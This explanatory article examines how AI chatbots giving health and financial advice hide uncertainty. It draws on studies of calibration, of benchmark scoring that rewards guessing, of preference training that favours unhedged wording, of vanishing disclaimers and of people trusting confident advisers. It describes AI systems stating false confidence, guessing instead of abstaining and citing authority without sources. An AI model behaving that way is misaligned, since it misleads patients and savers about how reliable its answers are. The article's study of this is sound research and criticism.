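# Over-reliance on confident AI advice about health and money, and the ethics of hiding uncertainty

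## What is over-reliance on AI advice, and what counts as hiding uncertainty?

Over-reliance on AI advice means following an AI system's recommendation when it is wrong and the person's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. The problem matters in medicine and personal finance because many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini about their health and savings. These systems are often overconfident, meaning that the confidence they state or imply exceeds their accuracy. Someone who reads a confident answer and cannot tell how likely it is to be wrong has little reason to check it.

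Suppose a man with a sore back asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen, and it replies that he can, with food, for a few days. That is reasonable advice for most adults, but he takes a blood thinner that he didn't think to mention, and the combination raises his risk of bleeding. Nothing in the reply shows him that the advice depends on what other medicines he takes, or how often such advice is wrong for people who leave something out.

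Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, told a chatbot that her husband was joining her firm and asked how they should structure the business. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* she recalled being told, with no hint of doubt, that they needed an S corporation, a type of US company with some tax advantages. As she added facts, the recommendation changed to a limited liability company. Harrison caught the problem because she knew the field. A client with the same question might have stopped at the first answer, unaware that a few more facts would reverse it.

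### Following advice and trusting it

Both exchanges are examples of decision support, in which a system gives advice and a person makes the decision. The outcome depends on whether the advice is right and whether the person follows it.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

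Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice when it is right and would have improved the decision. Appropriate reliance, which covers two cells of the table, means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Always following advice or always ignoring it does not achieve this. If a chatbot is right 70 times in 100, following every answer can lead to up to 30 cases of over-reliance, and ignoring every answer can lead to up to 70 cases of under-reliance. The 30 is a maximum because over-reliance also requires that the person's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. A patient who follows a wrong answer that any doctor would also have given has been unlucky, and it would be odd to call that over-reliance.

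Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. A doctor who approves a program's reading of a scan without looking at the scan shows automation bias even when the program is right.

Reliance is also different from trust. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, follow earlier human factors research in treating trust as an attitude towards an agent under uncertainty and reliance as a choice about what to do. People use AI tools they only partly trust, perhaps because the tools are free and always available. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reported for the polling company Gallup that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools for it, while only 3% of all US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial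 expertise.

Measuring reliance is harder than asking about trust. *AI Consumer Research*, a survey that the firm Yonder carried out for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in April 2026, asked people who had used AI while shopping for financial products what they did afterwards. Depending on the product, between 14% and 25% said they had followed the suggestion, and between 62% and 80% said they had compared it with other information. Biswas and Lin looked at behaviour directly, in 368,644 exchanges where a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them the user asked for support or disputed the answer, and in the rest the user did neither. The logs don't show whether users checked elsewhere, so they probably understate checking, while the survey may well overstate it because people were describing their own behaviour. Neither source establishes whether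 the advice was right, which we would need to know to sort the cases into the cells of the table.

### Chance and ignorance

Whether advice was "right" is less obvious than it looks, because an answer can be uncertain for two quite different reasons.

One kind of uncertainty is chance in the world, which philosophers and statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. Nobody knows what the stock market will do next year, and asking the saver more questions would not settle it. If an adviser recommends a broad share fund to a thirty-year-old saving for retirement and the fund drops by a fifth the following spring, the drop does not make the recommendation wrong. The advice should be judged on whether it was sound given what anyone could have known at the time, and whether the adviser was honest about how far the fund might fall.

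The other kind is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty through ignorance, where someone knows the missing fact or could find it out. The blood thinner and the details of Harrison's business are examples. More information reduces this kind of uncertainty, which is why a good doctor asks about other medicines before recommending one. A chatbot that replies without asking leaves the uncertainty in place and gives no sign of it.

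An honest answer should reflect whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from missing information. When it comes from chance, the answer should give a range or a probability. When information is missing, the most useful response may be a question or a conditional answer, such as "yes, unless you take a blood thinner." Many cases involve both. Whether a patient will have a stroke in the next ten years is uncertain partly because she has not supplied her blood pressure readings and partly because of chance, which no reading would remove.

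### Calibration and discrimination

An adviser can help a person decide when to check an answer by stating a confidence level for each one, provided those levels are reliable. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. When an adviser is well calibrated, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

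A common measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester collects $n$ answers and sorts them into $M$ bins by stated confidence. For each bin $B_m$ the tester works out the average stated confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and the share of answers that were right, $\text{acc}(B_m)$. The ECE is the average gap between the two, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it, $|B_m|$:

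$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Take 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, of which 70 are right. All of them fall into a single bin, so the sum has one term:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{100}{100} \times |0.70 - 0.90| = 0.20$$

The gap is 20 percentage points, and all of it is overconfidence. (The formula takes absolute values, so an adviser who was 20 points too modest would get the same score. To learn the direction of the error one has to look at the bins.)

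If the developer fixes this by lowering the stated confidence to 70% on every answer, the ECE falls to zero and the system is perfectly calibrated. But the stated confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because the 30 wrong answers carry the same label as the 70 right ones. Another system might state 90% confidence on 60 of the answers and get 54 right, and state 40% on the other 40 and get 16 right. It also gets 70 answers right and has an ECE of zero, but its users can see which answers to check with a doctor or an accountant.

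The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The system that states 70% every time scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, while the one that separates its answers into 90% and 40% scores about 0.79.

An average can also hide overconfidence that affects one group of people. A health chatbot might state 80% confidence in every answer and receive two questions about common complaints for every one about a rare disease. If it answers 95% of the common questions correctly and 50% of the rare ones, its overall accuracy is 80% and the ECE is again zero, but patients with rare diseases get answers that are overconfident by 30 points.

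Chatbots usually express uncertainty in words rather than percentages, which makes their calibration harder to measure. To score "this is most likely a muscle strain," a tester must first decide what number "most likely" stands for. Biswas and Lin therefore distinguish hedging, which is a way of talking, from calibration. An answer can use "may" and "might" repeatedly and still give a poor idea of how likely it is to be wrong.

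### How an answer hides uncertainty

Hiding uncertainty means giving someone an answer without a usable signal of how likely it is to be wrong, when that likelihood could change the decision. Expressed uncertainty is any signal to the user that an answer may be wrong, whether in words, numbers, ranges or a refusal to answer. Abstention means declining to answer or passing the question to a person when confidence is too low.

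The most obvious way to hide uncertainty is to state an uncertain claim as if it were certain. The advice "You need to be an S corporation", for example, did not account for the facts that later proved it wrong. Perhaps more often, the answer doesn't claim to be certain, but it is fluent, orderly and complete, like an encyclopaedia entry. Because it expresses no doubt, the reader assumes there is none.

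A single number can also mislead by hiding uncertainty. If a saver with $100,000 asks what it will be worth in twenty years, an AI might answer about $387,000. That is correct if the money grows 7% a year, but at 4% it would be about $219,000, and at 10% about $673,000. The answer should be a range, because a single figure makes an assumption about the market look like a fact about the saver's retirement.

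A generic disclaimer that never varies does little to solve the problem. Putting "AI can make mistakes; consult a professional" under every answer is like stating 70% confidence every time. It may be accurate on average, but it doesn't help readers distinguish an answer about ibuprofen that is safe to follow from one that is dangerous. In the survey behind the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 73% already knew that AI can provide inaccurate information. They lack a way to tell which information is inaccurate.

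Biswas and Lin document another form, borrowed authority. Their example is an assistant's claim that, according to an agency's official notice, applications close on Friday, with no link to the notice. They searched their chatbot replies for language that invokes research, reports or experts and detected it in 31.9%, while only 1.33% contained a written web address. In a small audit, about two thirds of the detector's hits were genuine, which would lower the first figure to roughly 21%. Even then, replies that appealed to authority would outnumber those with a web address by about sixteen to one. The saved records may have lost some links that users saw, and the conversations covered subjects beyond health and money.

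Uncertainty can be hidden in any of these ways without anyone intending to hide it. A language model may have no reliable estimate of how likely it is to be wrong on a particular question, in which case there is none to hide. But a company that has tested its model on thousands of medical questions knows the model's error rate on them and decides whether to tell users.

### Who is asking, and with what tools

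A decision-support tool for professionals and a chatbot for the public can run on the same model, but their users are in very different positions. A doctor has clinical authority, meaning the licence, training and accountability that entitle her to diagnose and treat. She can check a program's suggestion against her own examination of the patient. Before treatment she must also obtain informed consent, which is the patient's agreement to care after being told the risks and alternatives that matter to the choice. An investment adviser may be a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act with loyalty and care in another person's interest. When a patient or saver consults a chatbot directly, no such professional is involved. The user must choose which facts to supply and judge the answer, often without the training to do either well.

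The FCA draws a similar line between general-purpose chatbots, which it says fall outside regulation, and tools set up specifically to give financial advice, which would probably come within its remit. The boundary between activities that a financial regulator supervises and those it does not is called the regulatory perimeter. Some users already go beyond asking for advice. Among people who used AI for personal finance tasks in the FCA survey, 61% asked it to suggest what they should do, and 14% gave it continuing access to their data, accounts or software. The term "decision support" no longer fits once a program moves money by itself, because the person no longer makes the decision.

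Two surveys suggest that about a third of US adults use AI chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, 25% used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of the health users, 95% found the information at least somewhat helpful, though people can find an answer helpful before they learn it is wrong. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the US health policy research organisation KFF, put use over the past year at 32%. OpenAI, which has a product to promote, reports in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about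 healthcare every day.

King's Health Partners (2026), with Responsible AI UK and the Policy Institute at King's College London, surveyed 2,093 adults in Britain in March 2026 and found that 15% had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. Of those who had sought health advice from AI, 21% had decided against seeing a professional because of a chatbot's answer. These people relied on AI, but they over-relied on it only if they needed a doctor, and we can't tell from a survey how many did. Professional use seems much lower. The same study puts the share of GPs who use AI in clinical decision-making at 8%, while the public's average guess was 39%.

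Figures on money vary far more. In the FCA survey of 5,026 UK consumers, 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task. Gallup and the financial advice firm Edward Jones surveyed 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over (Associated Press, 2026). Their 18% figure for AI use covers only people who had sought guidance, about three quarters of the total, so the share of all adults is nearer 14%. The data company JD Power surveyed 4,000 people and found that 40% had used AI to help manage their finances in the previous three months, according to Michigan Public. In TD Bank's survey of 2,500 consumers, the figure was 55%, up from 10% a year earlier, according to American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*.

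The spread from 14% to 55% is too wide for sampling error to explain. The surveys used different questions and sampled different groups, and "help manage their finances" may include asking about cheaper groceries. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) is more informative because it separates looking up information from acting on it. Among 1,000 US adults in March 2026, 25% had used AI for their finances in some way. Only 9% had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what they learned, and 5% had made a specific investment.

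## Why do AI advisers sound surer than they should?

Developers train a language model in two stages, and confident errors can come from either. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. During post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions, usually by rewarding answers that do well on tests or that people prefer.

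Some of the errors start in pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of birthdays. No pattern connects one person's birthday to another's, so a model can't work out a date that its training text never mentions, but it can easily produce one that looks right. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The maximum dose of a rarely used drug, or the withdrawal rules of an obscure pension scheme, may be much the same kind of fact.

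That explains why a model gets answers wrong, but not why it guesses when it could reply "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to how developers test models.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know." Guessing therefore earns a higher expected score than abstaining, even when a model has only a 5% chance of being right.

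Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second model scores 70 and the first scores 60, even though the second gave 30 wrong answers. A developer who wants to climb the rankings will release the second model. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its marking scheme could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

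Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. The tester chooses a confidence threshold $t$ and states it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a 70% chance of being right can expect $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$ points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it can expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so it should answer. Under this rule the guesser in the example falls from 70 points to −20, while the abstainer keeps its 60. At a threshold of 90% the penalty rises to 9 points, which might suit a question about a drug dose better than a question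 about what a medical term means.

Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because under the usual scoring a guess still pays whenever the search fails to turn up an answer.

The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute. It is less certain how much of today's overconfidence it explains, because Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules and compare the results. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains a confident tone. On a test that counts only right answers, "probably 30 September" earns the same point as "30 September," so a model would lose no points by sounding tentative.

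### Training on what people prefer

Preference training may explain more of the tone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If confident wording gets higher scores, the language model will learn to sound confident whether or not its answers are right.

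Two papers from 2024 found this bias. One of them, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, reports tests in which researchers attached a high or a low confidence score to the same response and ran both versions through a range of reward models. Every reward model favoured the version with the high score, some much more strongly than others. Language models trained with RLHF also expressed too much confidence on questions about science, arithmetic and professional knowledge.

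*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looks at confidence expressed in words instead of numbers. It separates strengtheners, such as "I'm certain," from weakeners, such as "I think." The reward model in the study gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with strengtheners 0.82 and statements with weakeners −1.86. The units mean nothing outside that reward model, but the order suggests that a model that learns from these scores should end up writing plain, unqualified prose, which is how most chatbot answers hide uncertainty.

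Human choices showed a similar pattern. When comparing the answers people chose with those they rejected, the researchers found a bias against weakeners but no preference for strengtheners. The comparison can't fully separate style from quality, since some of the hedged answers may have been worse.

Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. So at least for that model, pretraining produced usable information about uncertainty, and post-training damaged it. All of these models are old, and developers have since changed their methods, so I would treat the 2024 results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measurement of current chatbots.

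### Internal probabilities and stated confidence

The GPT-4 plots measure probabilities inside the model, which can differ a good deal from the confidence it expresses in words.

To generate text, a language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and converts the scores into probabilities. On a multiple-choice question with $K$ options, a tester can read off the logits for the letters A, B, C and so on at the point where the model answers. If option $k$ has logit $\ell_k$, its probability is

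$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Four options with logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 have probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%, so the internal confidence in the first option is about 61%.

Testers measure verbalised confidence by asking the model to give a number for how sure it is of its answer. The model generates "90%" as it generates any other text, so the number may not match the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Training that favours confident language can push the number up.

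*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with their internal probability for the option they chose, using 500 medical exam questions with the right answers removed. For LLaMA-3, a small open model from Meta, stated confidence averaged 97%, while internal probability averaged 28%, close to the 25% expected from picking at random among four options. For Mistral-7B, another small open model, the figures were 99.8% and 65.7%.

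OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average stated confidence of 86.3%, close to its internal probability of 88.3%. Both were far too high, because it gave the appropriate response only 38.2% of the time. Replacing a chatbot's stated confidence with its internal probabilities might therefore help with some models but not others.

Measuring the probability a model gives an answer would also be harder outside a multiple-choice exam, because a reply about back pain has no options A to D. The probability of one diagnosis is split among "muscle strain," "a strained muscle" and many other wordings, and a tester has to add up their probabilities to get a useful figure.

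### Missing facts

A model can also be overconfident because the question leaves something out. Kalai and colleagues set this problem aside, since they define an error by the question and the answer alone, not by facts the user never mentioned. Their theory doesn't cover the man who didn't mention his blood thinner or Harrison's question about her business.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues tried to test this directly in their August 2026 study. They gave five models 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams, and asked each model for an answer and a confidence level.

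The first experiment used the same questions and options with four versions of the prompt. The first version had no warning, the second noted that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the third mentioned ambiguity and asked the model to consider it. The fourth had the strongest warning, which said the information might not support a fully certain diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. Average stated confidence was only 1 to 4 percentage points lower with the strongest warning than with none, depending on the model.

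The researchers see this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, which I think is too harsh. The warnings removed no information, and accuracy changed by less than 3 points for every model, so a well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence about the same. The warnings also had some effect on the most dangerous errors. For GPT-4o-mini, wrong answers stated with high confidence fell from 24.8% to 16.2% of all answers.

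In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so every other choice was wrong. The table shows each model's results on the original questions, without a warning, and after the change.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Stated confidence on original questions | Chose "insufficient information" after the change | Wrong with confidence above 80% after the change |
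|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

No model abstained even four times in ten. (The paper also prints a 79.8% rate of wrong answers for LLaMA-3, which can't be right if the model abstained 15.6% of the time. The two should add up to 100%.)

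GPT-5 abstained about half as often as GPT-4o and gave a wrong answer to four questions out of five. But its average stated confidence dropped from 81% to 69%, and it was confidently wrong less often than any other model. Its uncertainty showed in the confidence figure, which a user would see only by asking for it.

Still, removing the right option is a poor imitation of a patient who leaves something out, because the question still contains all its original facts. A doctor who knew the answer would reply "none of these" rather than "insufficient information," which isn't quite true. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a tendency to choose the nearest option on a multiple-choice test, as you would expect from models trained mostly on questions that have an answer. A closer test would delete the blood thinner from the case notes and count how often the model asks about other medicines.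 The models tested are also well behind current ones, and GPT-5's results suggest that stated confidence, at least, was improving.

### Fewer disclaimers

As AI models became more fluent and more accurate, medical disclaimers largely disappeared from their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

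The 2022 figure is less reliable than the overall trend because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The averages also combine very different rates from different companies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same year, did so in 2.5%. By 2025 the four models in the study had similar rates. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%.

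In 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about medication safety and interactions, where patients would have needed them. The disclaimers seem to have depended more on how sensitive the subject was than on the chance of a harmful mistake.

Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to accept as an average across models, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26.0% to 68.8% of images, depending on the type. The other three models gave almost none, so disclaimers probably did become less common. Across all image types, models with better diagnostic accuracy tended to include fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64.

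One fairly innocent explanation for that correlation is that developers dropped the warnings as the answers got better. Preference training could have had the same effect if people found the warnings annoying. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, because companies don't publish the relevant details of their training.

These figures overstate the loss of caution in one respect, because the researchers did not count advice to see a doctor. They also used the developers' programming interface, so they would have missed any standing notice that a consumer app may show outside the answer. The figures don't measure whether disclaimers change what people do.

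### How much current models differ

Leading models differ in how often they guess, even if these pressures affect every developer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of difficult factual questions to measure both models' knowledge and their recognition of gaps in it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark, and the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including health, law and business. Models answer without web search or other tools.

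The firm reports what it calls a hallucination rate. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it,

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or answering in part, when it fails to answer a question correctly.

| Model | Developer | Rate | Measured in 2026 |
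|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | October |

The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, the setting at which they use the most computation per answer, and the Google models ran at high effort.

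Astra's 59% rate leaves out every question the model gets right, so it doesn't mean that more than half of its answers are false. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a similar rate even though it answers most questions correctly. According to Artificial Analysis, it gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, the highest of any model. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must get about 12% wrong. It abstains or answers in part on the remaining 9% or so, which gives a rate of roughly $12/21$, or 57%.

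A weaker model that gets 30% right and has a rate of only 20% would give wrong answers to 14% of all questions ($0.2 \times 70$), which is more than Fable does. If we set partial answers aside, an answer from the weaker model would have a 32% chance of being wrong, against about 13% for one from Fable. For a patient deciding whether to act on an answer, that chance matters more than the rate.

The rate is useful only alongside accuracy, because it can also make a weak model look good. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard at 8%.

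It also doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't account for how confident each answer sounds. It treats every wrong answer as a guess, even when the model learned a falsehood from its training text and has no internal sign of doubt. And the questions are about general facts, so a low rate doesn't show that a model will ask a man with a sore back what other medication he is taking.

Different testers may use "hallucination rate" to mean different things. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a rate of 4.2% and then, later the same day, 2%. The 2% may not measure the same thing as the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two figures don't show that the newer model is thirty times worse.

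Even with these limits, a spread from 4% to 59% is hard to reconcile with the idea that overconfidence is built into language models. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models that developers have not adjusted further. To prove that hallucinations can be avoided, they give the simple example of a program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates but would be a poor adviser, so the practical question is whether a model can guess rarely and still be useful.

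Gemini 4 Carbon suggests that a model can guess rarely and still score well. In October it had an 11% hallucination rate, the top score on AA-Omniscience and first place in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. At medium effort its rate is 4%, so the effort setting seems to change how often it guesses. The field has also improved. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. Fable now gives more than six right answers for every wrong one, even though the firm has removed many of the easier questions.

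How often a model guesses depends heavily on its developer's choices, and the incentives for those choices are starting to change. Artificial Analysis now gives the hallucination rate 5% of the weight in its overall ranking, so wrong guesses can lower a model's ranking. Accuracy on the same questions still counts for twice as much.

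## Why do people follow advice that sounds sure?

People tend to follow confident advice because they can rarely tell how accurate an adviser is and instead judge by how sure the adviser sounds. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic.

The name comes from *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), which reports three experiments with fictional financial advisers. College students compared two advisers who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. Both predicted the same number of stocks correctly, but one was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). Students also tended to think that this adviser knew more and had been right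 more often.

The habit is sensible when confidence and accuracy go together. Suppose a human adviser gets 70 questions in 100 right, and sounds sure on 80% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones. The chance that a sure-sounding answer is right is then

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.56}{0.62} \approx 0.90$$

Suppose a human adviser is right 70% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when they sound sure. If a chatbot is also right 70% of the time but always sounds sure, someone who trusts its confidence as much as the adviser's will expect it to be right 90% of the time, which is 20 percentage points too high.

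### When people can see an adviser's record

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether people still follow confident advisers once they can see how accurate those advisers have been. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs, received an estimate from a fictional adviser and then revised their guesses. More accurate guesses earned more lottery tickets for a $100 prize. Confident advisers stated about 95% confidence on average and unconfident ones about 30%. Each adviser was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five.

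The researchers measured persuasion by how far people moved towards the advice:

$$\text{persuasion} = \frac{|\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first guess}|}$$

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 162 has a score of 0.6.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Persuasion by confident advisers | Persuasion by unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
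| Free, after every photograph | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, people moved almost all the way to a confident adviser's estimate, whether or not it was right. When feedback was free, the difference between confident and unconfident advisers was small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy did matter, as advisers who were right scored 0.82 and those who were wrong scored 0.53. Participants also gave their lowest credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong.

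Charging for feedback comes closest to ordinary life, where checking advice takes time or money. When there was a charge, 35% of people with a confident adviser ever paid to check, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confidence made the advice more persuasive and made people less likely to find out that it was wrong.

Without feedback, people gave confident, accurate advisers an average credibility rating of 3.54, well below the 4.41 such advisers received when feedback showed they were right. Yet people moved about as far towards the advice in both cases. This may help explain why people who tell pollsters they have little confidence in AI's financial expertise still use it for guidance.

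Price and Stone's students did see how the stocks turned out, and they still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that those students had less reason to pay attention, since they made no predictions and apparently had no money at stake. The overconfidence was also much harder to spot. Both advisers predicted the same direction for every stock and were right about 18 of the 24, but if one gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the other gave it 80%. Whenever the stock did rise, 80% looked like the better forecast. A visible record may therefore expose an adviser who is 95% sure and always wrong, but not one who is usually right and somewhat too sure, which is closer to how today's chatbots behave.

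Chatbot users seldom see even that much of a record. A sore back often gets better whatever the advice was, and a risky combination of drugs may do no visible harm for months. The results of a pension choice can take decades to appear, and by then it is hard to tell bad advice from bad luck in the markets. Users get feedback when they know enough to spot a mistake, but a run of good answers on familiar subjects may lead them to trust the chatbot on subjects where they can't judge it. On those subjects they have to look for feedback themselves, and the experiment with lottery tickets suggests that a confident answer makes them less likely to look.

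### Confidence labels on right and wrong advice

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested whether people respond to confidence the same way when the adviser appears to be an AI system. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggested answer with a label that described the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could keep their first answer or change it.

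The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on ten of the twenty puzzles, which was still more accurate than people in a pilot study, who solved about 26% without help. On eight puzzles, the advice was labeled high confidence if it was right and low confidence if it was wrong. On seven, the labels were reversed, and on the other five they showed moderate confidence.

| | Label matched the advice | Label did not match |
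|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Automation bias score | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias score | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The automation bias score covers cases where a person's first answer was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong. It compares the odds of ending up with a wrong answer with the odds of keeping the right one:

$$\text{AB} = \frac{\text{odds}(\text{first answer right, AI wrong, final answer wrong})}{\text{odds}(\text{first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right})}$$

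A score of 0.46 means that roughly 46 people abandoned a right answer for every 100 who kept one, or about one person in three. A score of 0.14 means about one in eight. The score directly measures over-reliance because the person's own judgement had been right.

The conservatism bias score measures under-reliance. When a person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, it compares the odds of staying wrong with the odds of correcting the mistake. Needless doubt also kept many people from correcting their mistakes. About four in five stayed wrong when right advice had a low-confidence label, compared with a little over a third when it had a high-confidence label.

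Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated," but these puzzles test discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, as much as calibration. Every high-confidence label was on a right answer and every low-confidence label was on a wrong one, so the labels separated the two perfectly. A system can be well calibrated without doing this.

Wrong advice counted as miscalibrated only if its confidence label was high, so the automation bias result can be read more simply as showing that people were far more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice that sounded sure (0.46) than for wrong advice that didn't (0.14).

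The difference between 20 points and 2 is less surprising given that participants saw matching and mismatching labels mixed together, with no indication of which to believe. Anyone who followed the high labels and ignored the low ones would do well on the puzzles with matching labels and badly on the others. The two groups also contained different puzzles, always in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the difficulty of the puzzles.

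Participants rated advice with matching labels as slightly more useful than advice with misleading ones, at 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale. The researchers suggest that participants sensed when a label was misleading. But the confidence level on the label made a bigger difference. Advice labeled highly confident scored 2.48 and advice labeled slightly confident scored 1.87, even though the lower label was often more accurate.

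### Judging confidence from prose

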